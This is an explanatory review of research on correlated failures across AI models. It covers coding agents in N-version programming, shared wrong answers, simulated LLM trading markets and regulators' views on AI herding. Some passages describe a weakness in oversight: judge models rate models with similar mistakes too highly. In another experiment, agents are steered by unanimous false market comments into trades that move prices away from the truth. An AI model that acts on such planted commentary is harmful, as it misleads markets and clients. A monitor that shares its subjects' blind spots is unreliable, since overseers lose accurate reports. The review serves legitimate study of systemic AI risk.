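A company that depends on one AI model could keep a second one from another developer, so that a bad update like those to GPT-4o or Claude Code would not affect both. The second model is a useful check only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Researchers tested this idea on ordinary software forty years ago, with disappointing results.

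### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. The benefit depends on how independently the versions fail. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the wing flaps of its A310.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases and then ran on a million more.

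Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. Even if every program had failed on 1% of the tests, which is worse than any of them did, only about one in 5,000 experiments of this size would include a test that eight programs failed, if failures were independent.

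Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused the critics of describing the experiment inaccurately.

### The same test with AI coding agents

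In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI agents. They used 23 models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each to write three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 test cases and were then tested on a million more.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Most of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5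 is big enough.

The published figures are closely consistent with 18 of the 48 programs making this mistake and failing the same 419 tests. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Using different agents made identical failures slightly less common. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent failed exactly the same tests, compared with 55% of those from different agents.

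Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131, which they regard as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. However, most of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times and accounted for 218 of the original average of 387.

Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. If 18 programs have it, the probability that a randomly picked program has it is 37.5%. The probability that at least two programs in a random group of three have it, and so decide the vote, is 31%.

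Picking Codex would have worked better than voting, because none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the first 200 tests failed afterwards. But a buyer could hardly have known this from those 200 tests, since a program with the circle mistake had about a 92% chance of passing them. The experiment also covers only one specification, and each combination of model, harness and language produced only one program, so it can't show how often a model repeats its own mistakes.

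### Why raw agreement misleads

Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% of them by chance. High agreement between good models is therefore weak evidence that they share anything, and researchers compare their mistakes instead. One measure, called error consistency, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Error consistency counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91% of questions, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure into CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and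 uses the probability each model assigns to each answer.

Hard questions can still make unrelated models look alike. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the reason with a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for ordinary software. Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that two systems fail on question x, and suppose that their failures are independent once the question is fixed. Averaged over all questions, the probability that both fail is

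P(both fail) = E[a(x)] × E[b(x)] + Cov(a(x), b(x))

The covariance is positive if questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Suppose that each model gets 2% of the questions wrong in an easy half and 38% wrong in a hard half. Each is then wrong on 20% of all questions, and if their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on 4%. If their errors are instead independent within each half, both are wrong on (0.02² + 0.38²)/2, or 7.2%, even though they haven't learned any of the same falsehoods.

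A joint failure does the same damage whatever its cause, but the remedy may depend on the cause. If two models both fail a question because nobody has the necessary facts, adding a third model will not help. A third model trained on other sources might answer correctly if the first two failed because they learned the same false claim from the web.

### Different models, same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set of questions, most of which had ten options, the researchers tested 349 models, and pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

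Mistakes matched more often between models from the same company or with the same underlying design. They also matched more often between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get less variety than they would expect from two different brands.

Difficulty alone can't explain these results, because a hard question could lead different models to different wrong answers. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores this. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that 37 models all got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong answers, so the key itself may be wrong.

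Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so the researchers concluded that difficulty doesn't explain the trend. This suggests that better models really are more alike, but it doesn't show how much of the similarity within any one group comes from difficulty.

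They also tested what happens when one model grades another, which companies often do because human graders are slow and expensive. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. After the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy, similarity and score were still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge.

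The likely reason is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, with judges overrating models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. An operator who uses one model to check a fleet running on a similar model will therefore tend to miss the errors that the whole fleet makes.

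### Questions that defeat every model

Knowing how often each pair of models fails together is not enough to work out how often all of them do. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, as chance predicts. If the three models' errors are independent, all three are wrong on an eighth of the questions. But the rates for single models and pairs would be the same if all three were wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one was wrong on each of the rest, with those errors split evenly among the models. All three would then fail together twice as often, and a study that measured only pairs could not detect the difference.

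*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, fail together. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to how often each pair of models were wrong together predicted 2.3%, or about eight problems. A simpler version of the calculation was right for two models but too low by a factor of 2.5 for all 67. This pattern is consistent with a small set of problems that every model gets wrong.

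The estimate rests on only 17 shared failures, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best single model solved only 83.6% of the problems, which seems low for the leading models of mid-2026. Some of the 17 may therefore reflect strict grading or a wrong answer key, either of which would make every model appear to fail the same problem.

Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with and without a list of possible answers. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the list, and none with it. Guessing explains part of this difference. If 50 models guess at random among four options, the chance that they all miss a given question is less than one in a million. Agents rarely get a list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every model fails.

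### How much of this is difficulty?

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) concludes that most joint failure comes from question difficulty. The study used past results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. Median agreement on the CAPA measure was 0.498. After the study adjusted for each question's difficulty, the median remaining correlation between two models was −0.018, or practically zero. The two numbers come from different measures, so they are not a direct before-and-after comparison.

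The adjustment comes from educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty and a number for how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Such methods normally estimate both from the test-takers' answers, and here the test-takers are all AI models. If nearly all of the models learned the same false claim, nearly all of them will miss the question about it, and the method will classify that question as hard. The average correlation left after the adjustment will then be close to zero almost automatically. The method therefore can't detect a mistake that all the models share, though it can show that two models are more alike than most pairs.

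There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. The website Future Shock published the study itself and lists "Beacon Bot", presumably an AI system, as Zinner's co-author. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared, and outsiders cannot rerun the full analysis from the published data. To its credit, the study reports these limits, along with a prediction of its own that failed.

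Zinner also gave 1,500 new questions to ten models. This time a small correlation of 0.068 between models from different families remained after the adjustment. In a separate test with severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became 4.3 times as frequent, so a shared input can cause even models that normally have little in common to fail together.

Comparing models with people is one way to tell whether models fail together because the task is hard or because they share a flaw. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study in which three models and two dermatologists classified 656 images of skin conditions. The models were all right or all wrong together more often than chance predicts on darker skin, but not on lighter skin. The dermatologists' results showed no such difference, so the images of darker skin were probably not inherently harder, and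 the models shared a weakness. Neither Chen nor Zinner made this comparison. Difficulty probably accounts for a good part of the agreement between models, but nobody yet knows how much.

### One algorithm for many employers

Economists and computer scientists were studying shared algorithms before chatbots became popular. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed two firms that can both use the same algorithm to rank job applicants. They showed that sharing it can lower the overall quality of the people hired, even if the algorithm never malfunctions and is more accurate in each individual case than the firms' own judgement. Firms that share the algorithm both overlook any good applicant it underrates, whereas if they judged separately, one firm might hire an applicant the other had missed.

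*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example of this. Half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms can each hire a quarter of the applicants. The firms can screen applicants by their CVs or their letters, which are equally informative. Of the people hired, 69% are highly productive if both firms use the same source, compared with 73% if they use different ones.

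Kim and colleagues tested the theory with real CVs and job descriptions. They simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When every firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Fully independent rankings would have left out 0.3%, and a single ranking shared by all the firms would have left out 75%.

In other simulations, when each firm could hire only one person, firms did worst when they shared a model, but the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better. Firms did best with the newest model from each AI company. These models resembled one another more than randomly selected models did, but they were also more accurate.

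Later theoretical work is less alarming about shared algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, agree that several algorithms provide better information than one, provided the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and does not treat it as a grave risk to overall welfare. That result is about the quality of ordinary decisions, so it offers little reassurance about a sudden fault in an algorithm everyone uses.

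### Repeated runs of one model

Copies of one model repeat each other's mistakes more often than different models do. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and simulated votes among the programs. Voting in groups of five raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model had written all the programs in a group, that share was below 30%. Problem difficulty reduces the benefit of voting in both kinds of group, so it can't easily explain why the single-model groups did worse.

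Chen ran the best model repeatedly on the same questions and found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of different runs. The correlation between different models of similar accuracy was 0.42. Suppose every model is wrong on 20% of questions. When one run is wrong, a second run of the same model is also wrong 84% of the time, and a different model is wrong 54% of the time. At a correlation of 0.80, even a million copies are worth no more than 1.25 independent estimators.

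The distinction between difficulty and a shared flaw does not apply to copies of one model that receive the same question. The copies differ only in their random choice of words, so any correlation between their errors comes from questions that are hard for that model, whether or not they are hard for anyone else.

A correlation of 0.80 could arise if, out of 1,000 questions, the model always gets 736 right, always gets 136 wrong, and gets the other 128 right half the time. Someone who asks each question several times will notice the 128 because the answers keep changing, but the answers to the 136 will look as reliable as the answers to the 736.

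These experiments used short, self-contained tasks and gave every run the same question. Copies in a real fleet do different jobs, and none of the studies measured what share of them would fail if they all encountered the same trigger. A researcher could measure this by running one agent several hundred times on varied jobs, having it encounter the same misleading web page each time, and counting the failures. The test could then be repeated with many other pages. If nearly all the runs failed on some pages and almost none on others, the fleet's failures would be close to fully correlated.

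### Copies that try to differ

Sometimes copies of a model need to make different choices, for example so that they don't all contact the same server at once. Ballestero and colleagues tested whether they can by asking 16 models to name something from each of 12 categories, such as a city or a colour. They put each question to each model 50 times. In some runs the models had no further goal, and in others the researchers promised a reward for matching another player's answer or for giving a different one. They gave the same tasks to 301 people. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

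| Goal | Two copies of one model | Two models, averaged over all pairs | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Differ | 27% | 8% | 4% |

The first row shows how similar the players' answers are without any incentive, and the other two show how far the players adjust when given one. Models clearly adjust. When they had to give different answers, their written reasoning often mentioned choosing something obscure, which works unless both copies think of the same obscure answer. Telling a model that it was playing against an exact copy of itself lowered the rate of matching answers by only two percentage points, while using two different models lowered it much more.

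More randomness in the choice of words also reduced matches, but even at the highest setting copies matched more often than people did. The models could easily list many valid answers, so lack of knowledge did not cause the matches. When the researchers asked them to list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, two copies of the same model still matched 12% of the time. The main experiment used models available in November 2025, and newer ones may match less often.

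Two picks by an ordinary random number generator from 100 answers would match 1% of the time. Operators who want to spread out a fleet's work should therefore use such a generator to set each copy's delay, instead of asking the copies to choose their own.

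## Simulated markets in which language models trade

The studies in the previous section scored each answer separately. In a market, every trade moves the price that other traders see next, so a mistake that many copies share can change prices for all of them. Researchers have so far studied this almost entirely in simulations. There is no well-documented case in which language models disrupted a real market by trading alike.

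### Trades that correct a price, and the rest

Suppose a share trades at $100 and a trader has good reason to think it is worth $120. Buying it helps to push the price towards its value. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, researchers at MIT and Harvard split each trade a into a corrective part, which depends on the gap G between value and price, and a remainder r:

a = λ·G + r

λ is the number of shares a trader typically buys for each dollar of the gap. If λ is 1.5, a $20 gap leads to a purchase of 30 shares. A trader who buys 36 has a remainder of 6, perhaps because the price has been rising or a news story sounded promising.

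A remainder includes sensible reactions to anything other than the gap, so it is not necessarily a mistake. Remainders mostly cancel out across traders unless they are correlated, in which case they leave a correlation floor.

The researchers gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, subtracted the corrective part, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models.

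Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. A pair's average score on either measure predicted how strongly the two models' remainders correlated (p ≤ 0.001). Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference (p = 0.39 with one measure and 0.28 with the other).

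The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging over more models could not reduce it below a floor of 0.010. This implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging could remove at most about half of the variance.

The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be, because each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model affects six results. If the analysis treated the pairs as independent, as ordinary regressions do, its p-values are too small.

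The finding about companies is weaker still, because only three of the 21 pairs of models came from the same company. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, although the panel had seven, but the count is the same whichever model was left out. Kim and colleagues, who compared far more models, did find that models from the same company made more similar mistakes.

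Weaker models may also just be more erratic. Averaging five answers does not remove all random variation, and a model with noisy answers will correlate poorly with every other model. The researchers could test this by correlating each model's answers with its own answers from another set of runs. Several of the models they call "frontier" are small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models.

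### Accurate signals and false comments

The same researchers then built a market with one stock and 100 rounds of trading. The stock's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. Copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold random amounts. Each copy received recent prices, its cash and share holdings, and an imprecise signal of the true value. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the average net purchase per trader.

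The larger the share of traders that were language models, the closer the price stayed to the true value. This held for all three models in the experiment, with five runs per condition. The models that traded most aggressively on the gap between the price and the true value corrected the price best.

Improving prices in this experiment was easy, because noise traders ignore value altogether. A program that only bought below the signal and sold above it would also have improved them. The experiment shows that models act on a good signal when given one, but it does not show that they can work out what a share is worth.

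In another experiment, every agent also read eight comments about the market each round. In some runs the comments were generic and conflicting, and the models still made prices more accurate. In others, all eight comments said the signal overstated the share's value by 25–30% and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. In those runs, when all the traders were language models, the average price error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders.

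The agents' reasoning explains this. After the value rises to $120, the price is still near $100, so the agents should buy. An agent that believes the comments cuts the $120 signal by 25%, concludes that the share is worth $90, and sells. All the other agents have read the same comments, so their orders push the price in the same direction.

| Model | Shares bought per dollar of gap | Remaining price error, accurate information | Orders in the right direction, false comments |
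|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.51 | $1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 | 42% |

The Gemini figures are for Flash Lite with accurate information and for Flash with false comments. With generic comments, all the models' orders went in the right direction. Even a trader who always sells is right whenever the price is too high, so the figures in the last column do not mean that the models partly resisted the false comments.

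The comparison with noise traders is somewhat unfair, because noise traders cannot read comments and so cannot be misled by them. A group of people who read the same eight comments and could not check them might also have sold. Real commentary is rarely unanimous, and a real trader can look at a company's accounts. The experiment also had only three runs per condition. It shows how much damage a shared falsehood can do once agents accept it, but not how often that would happen.

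The market experiments also don't show that better models make markets riskier. They compared only three models, and the researchers base that claim mainly on the 21 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, did worst on direction when comments were false, but those comments raised price volatility less for Sonnet than for the other two.

Each run used copies of one model, so the experiments could not show whether a mixture of models would do better. The researchers' theory suggests that mixing helps only partly. It divides the remainder into reactions shared within a family of models, circumstances common to all traders, and individual variation. If these have variances of 2, 3 and 5, the correlation is (2 + 3)/10 = 0.5 between two copies of one model and 3/10 = 0.3 between two models from different families.

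All agents in the simulation started with the same cash and shares, which was the main circumstance they had in common. They tended to run out of one or the other at similar moments, much as trading firms reached their limits together in the flash crash. Real investors start with different portfolios, which would weaken this effect.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a stock market in which language models were given different trading strategies, and found that they followed those strategies consistently. An operator could therefore make copies of a model trade differently by giving them different strategies, but a popular harness that gives every copy the same strategy could make them all trade alike.

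### How AI-managed savings could sell together

Agents can also sell together without any false information. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage savings for many clients. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, so the study tests how those rules would affect a market, not how any real model would trade.

Each agent forms opinions about 20 shares and adjusts its client's portfolio to match. Clients consult their agents more often after large market moves, so the agents trade more at those times. The agents also run an automatic risk check every day. Half of them follow a volatility target, which cuts the client's shareholdings when prices swing too much. Three in ten follow a loss limit, which halves the shareholdings when the client's portfolio has fallen by more than 15%.

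The volatility target synchronises trades more than any other part of the design. Each client's target is proportional to the share of savings they normally keep in the stock market, so cautious and bold clients reach their targets at the same time, when the market's annual volatility passes about 20%. If volatility rises to 40%, agents with this rule cut their clients' shareholdings by about half, all within a day.

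Those sales lower prices, which can trigger more sales, but the branching ratio of this cascade is small. Even in a harsher version of the simulation, where every agent had risk rules, it reached only an estimated 0.06, enough to enlarge a fall by about 6%. Most of the damage therefore comes from the agents all reacting to the same rise in volatility, rather than to one another's sales.

Kohli based ordinary share-price movements on 8,312 days of real returns between 1990 and 2022. Other numbers are rougher. Kohli used one company's 80.5% share of worldwide chatbot use as a proxy for its share of AI-managed savings. The assumed similarity of 0.48 between different companies' models comes from the panel of seven models described above, so the two studies are not independent evidence on that point. Nobody knows how much of the market AI agents will manage, so Kohli tried values from 1% to 15%.

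With these inputs, the opinions of all the agents together are worth only about two independent opinions:

N_eff = 1 / [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c)·H)]

Here h = 0.4 is the part of each opinion specific to the client, c = 0.48 is the similarity between companies' models, and H = 0.66 is the probability that two random clients use the same company. With an unlimited number of equally popular companies, H would fall to zero, but N_eff would rise only to 3.5. The value of h is an assumption. If agents ignored their clients' circumstances (h = 0), N_eff would be about 1.2.

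Kohli measures harm by how far the agents push the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. In those periods, they push it down by at least 0.62% when they manage 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. The harm grows more slowly than the agents' share because the simulation assumes that price impact rises with the square root of the amount sold, so four times the selling moves prices twice as far.

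Kohli also tested the effect of speed by comparing the agents with an older kind of automated adviser that has the same opinions but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The faster agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the older adviser did, though the estimates are imprecise. The staggered dates work like jitter, since they keep clients from all selling on the same day.

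Kohli also ran simulations that added the agents to real price histories. The table shows the largest fall in an index of the 20 shares, and how much deeper it was when agents managed 10% of the market.

| Period | Fall without the agents | Change with the agents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | +2.5 |
| 2000–01 | 26.3% | +1.1 |
| 2008 | 67.8% | −1.5 |
| 2011 | 18.8% | +1.8 |
| 2018 | 23.2% | +0.9 |
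| 2020 | 39.7% | +8.6 |
| 2022 | 17.8% | −0.2 |

The agents did the most harm in the sudden crash of 2020. In the slow decline of 2008, they sold early and bought again before the bottom, so the lowest point was slightly higher. The changes in 2018 and 2022 are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 2020 figure may be too high, because Kohli added the agents' sales to a price history that already included sales by real funds with volatility targets.

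### Why slower selling helped and more varied opinions did not

Kohli then changed one feature at a time, with agents managing 5% of the market. Spreading each trade over five days made the worst falls 24% smaller, and spreading it over ten days made them 36% smaller. Slower selling gives other buyers time to arrive. In the simulation, 5% of the outstanding selling pressure fades each day. Part of the ten-day reduction comes from Kohli measuring harm over five-day periods, which include only some of a ten-day sale.

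Replacing the dominant company with ten equally popular ones made no measurable difference. An agent that prefers one share to another usually sells one and buys the other, which changes their relative prices but takes little money out of the market. The risk rules make agents sell everything together, whatever their opinions, so models from ten companies would still sell on the same day if they followed the same volatility rule.

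Making opinions more specific to each client made the worst falls up to 6% larger. Adding random noise to opinions made the falls up to 12% larger, because the agents' opinions kept changing. At the highest noise setting, agents replaced the equivalent of their whole portfolio more than 11 times a year, and clients' risk-adjusted returns dropped by about 2.3 percentage points a year.

Varying the agents' risk rules worked much better than varying their opinions. When agents had different volatility targets, loss limits and ways of measuring risk, the worst falls were 52% smaller. This helped mainly with volatility targets, which all clients otherwise reach at the same time. Clients already reach their loss limits at different points because they hold different proportions of their savings in shares. A client with 90% in shares loses 15% of their savings when the market falls by about 17%,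 while a client with 45% in shares reaches that loss only after a fall of about 33%. Selling more slowly helped more with loss limits.

Having more companies did reduce the market's fall when only one company's model was wrong. Kohli gave some agents falsely pessimistic opinions for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when this affected only the dominant company, which had about 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal companies. But when every company's agents received the same false news, the market fell by about 1.2% however many companies there were. This agrees with the experiment on false comments, where the trouble came from what all the agents read.

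The simulation accounts for investors who might look for bargains during a fall only by having selling pressure fade at a fixed rate, and it leaves out traders who might anticipate the agents' sales and sell ahead of them. These two groups could make the falls smaller or larger, and a simulation with a fixed rule for price impact cannot show which.

### Evidence from real markets

Common selling rules have already done harm in real markets. Kohli points to October 1987, when investors had $60–90 billion under "portfolio insurance" formulas that sold shares as prices fell, and to August 2007, when computer-driven funds with similar holdings cut them at the same time. Separate programs also reacted alike in the flash crash. All three cases involved programs with fixed rules, so they support Kohli's mechanism but do not show how language models would trade.

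Firms still seem to give AI agents limited freedom in the most important parts of finance. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published survey results in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions under human control. The share of firms that let agents act matters more for simultaneous selling. Of the same firms, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. A firm can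 appear in several of these groups.

These are percentages of firms, not of money, and they cover much more than trading. One large asset manager among the 2% could matter more than dozens of small firms. A better measure would be the value of the trades that agents make without approval, and how much of that value depends on each model.

### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, is preparing simulations with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. They will compare language models that manage portfolios with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same conditions (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). This comparison is missing from the research described here, because the MIT and Harvard researchers compared models only with random traders and Kohli used only rules.

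According to a poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, the project also aims to find out what makes agents' decisions correlated, whether stress amplifies the correlation, and which interventions change it. The partners plan a working prototype and a report. They had published no results when the BIS last updated its description in June 2026, and in late November Business Quarter still described the Bank as examining the question. So the project shows that central banks take herding seriously, but it is not yet evidence that language models herd.

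### The Bank of England's view and the idea of a halt for AI trading

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has been warning about AI trading since 2024. In a speech that year, he said that trading agents could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that their goals could conflict with the public good (summarised in FIN.'s *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*).

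In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, but he named herding as something to watch (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ready supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These statements are compatible, since the first was about current risk and the second was about what agents might do.

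The same parliamentary committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank was running simulations and working with other countries to understand how agents might affect trading.

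Breeden's speech in June went further and raised the possibility of circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. She presented this as a question for the simulations to explore, not as a plan. Another was whether public policy goals could be built into agents' objectives. The FCA's *Mills Review* expects risks to shift from single firms to the whole system as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them, but argues that regulators should not rush to write rules.

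By November 2026 the Bank of England was somewhat more worried. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. The committee also recognised that agents could speed up withdrawals and sales even if each one worked as intended.

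The simulations suggest that a halt that stops only AI traders would help when there are false comments but make prices worse when information is accurate, because the language models were then the traders who brought the price back to its true value. Price bands on US exchanges have the same problem, since they can be triggered by real news as well as by a failure.

A halt based on prices could also miss slower selling. When Kohli's agents manage 5% of the market, the fall they cause in a bad five-day period can be as small as 1.4%, well below the 7% single-day fall that stops all US share trading. Kohli also tested a cap on the agents' daily trading that takes effect when their combined orders become unusually large, regardless of price. The tightest cap reduced the worst falls by 59% but was active on 54% of days. A looser cap, combined with slower trading and varied risk rules, reduced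 the worst falls by 63% and was active on fewer than 1% of days.

To use such a cap, a regulator would need to know the combined orders of agents on every platform, which no single firm can see. Kohli describes how platforms could calculate this total without revealing any client's trades. In the simulation, with a million or more clients, the method worked as well as exact data. But with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise added to protect clients' privacy triggered the cap on many ordinary days.

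## How much time people have to intervene

A trading cap like the one Kohli tested takes effect without anyone having to notice a problem. The need for an automatic measure like this depends on how fast a shared failure does harm and how fast people can respond. The table lists the incidents described so far in order of how long they took to stop, measured from the trigger.

| Case | What was shared | Trigger | Serious harm after | Detected after | Stopped after | Recovered after |
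|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Similar trading limits, the same prices | Large sell order | About 9 min | Unknown | 13 min, automatic pause | 36 min |
| Leap second, 2012 (Reddit) | Linux | Added second | Unknown | Unknown | 30–40 min, method unknown | 30–40 min |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code, reused flag | Orders at the market's opening | Probably minutes | Almost at once | 45 min, Knight stopped the orders | Unknown |
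| Robotaxis, 2025 | Software, remote operators | Dark traffic lights | Unknown | Unknown | 55 min after the surge in requests, service suspended | Unknown |
| Slammer, 2003 | Database software | One message | Under 10 min | Unknown | Within an hour at many sites, network blocks | Unknown |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Sensor code, rule file | Release of the file | Unknown | Unknown | 78 min, file withdrawn | Almost 11 days (99%) |
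| AWS, 2025 | One database's address | Two programs interfering | Almost at once | Under 50 min | 2 h 37 min, engineers restored the address | 14 h 32 min |
| Azure, 2012 | Guest agent | 29 February | Unknown | 75 min | 2 h 55 min, staff blocked customers' changes | 13 h 23 min (most clusters) |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2–4 h, method unknown | 2–4 h |
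| Claude desktop app, 2026 | Scheduler | Skipped hour | Almost at once | Under 11 h | Under 11 h, scheduled tasks disabled | Under 13 h |
| Ericsson, 2018 | Certificate | Expiry | At once | 9 min (SoftBank) | About 12 h to find a fix (O2) | Almost 23 h (O2) |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Parameters | Release of the update | Unknown | Within 3 days | About 5 days, update withdrawn | Unknown |
| Claude Code reasoning bug, 2026 | Harness | Return to an idle session | Unknown | Unknown | 15 days after release, bug fixed | Unknown |

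Where the time is known, people took at least half an hour to stop these failures by hand. The only faster stop was the exchange's automatic pause. But people's usual response is probably faster, because companies mostly publish detailed accounts of failures that got out of control, and a table like this leaves out the bad updates that engineers catch within minutes.

In the Azure outage, Microsoft's staff blocked customers' changes 100 minutes after the first alarm, having spent most of that time finding the bug. Blocking changes immediately would have meant taking an unprecedented worldwide step in response to an alarm nobody had explained yet.

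Knight also lost time looking for the cause. According to the SEC, another part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The router averaged almost 1,500 trades a second, so such a check could have found the mismatch within seconds.

### A formula for the window

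Suppose N copies are running and a share f of them fails. Each failing copy takes r actions a minute, and each action does harm h, such as a sum of money or a number of deleted files. Total harm grows by N·f·r·h a minute, so it reaches a limit H after

T = H / (N·f·r·h)

minutes. Subtracting the time to detect, decide and act gives the intervention window:

W = T − (t_detect + t_decide + t_act)

If W is negative, the harm passes the limit before anyone can stop it. Knight lost an average of $10.2 million a minute, so it had just under ten minutes to stop the losses before they reached $100 million.

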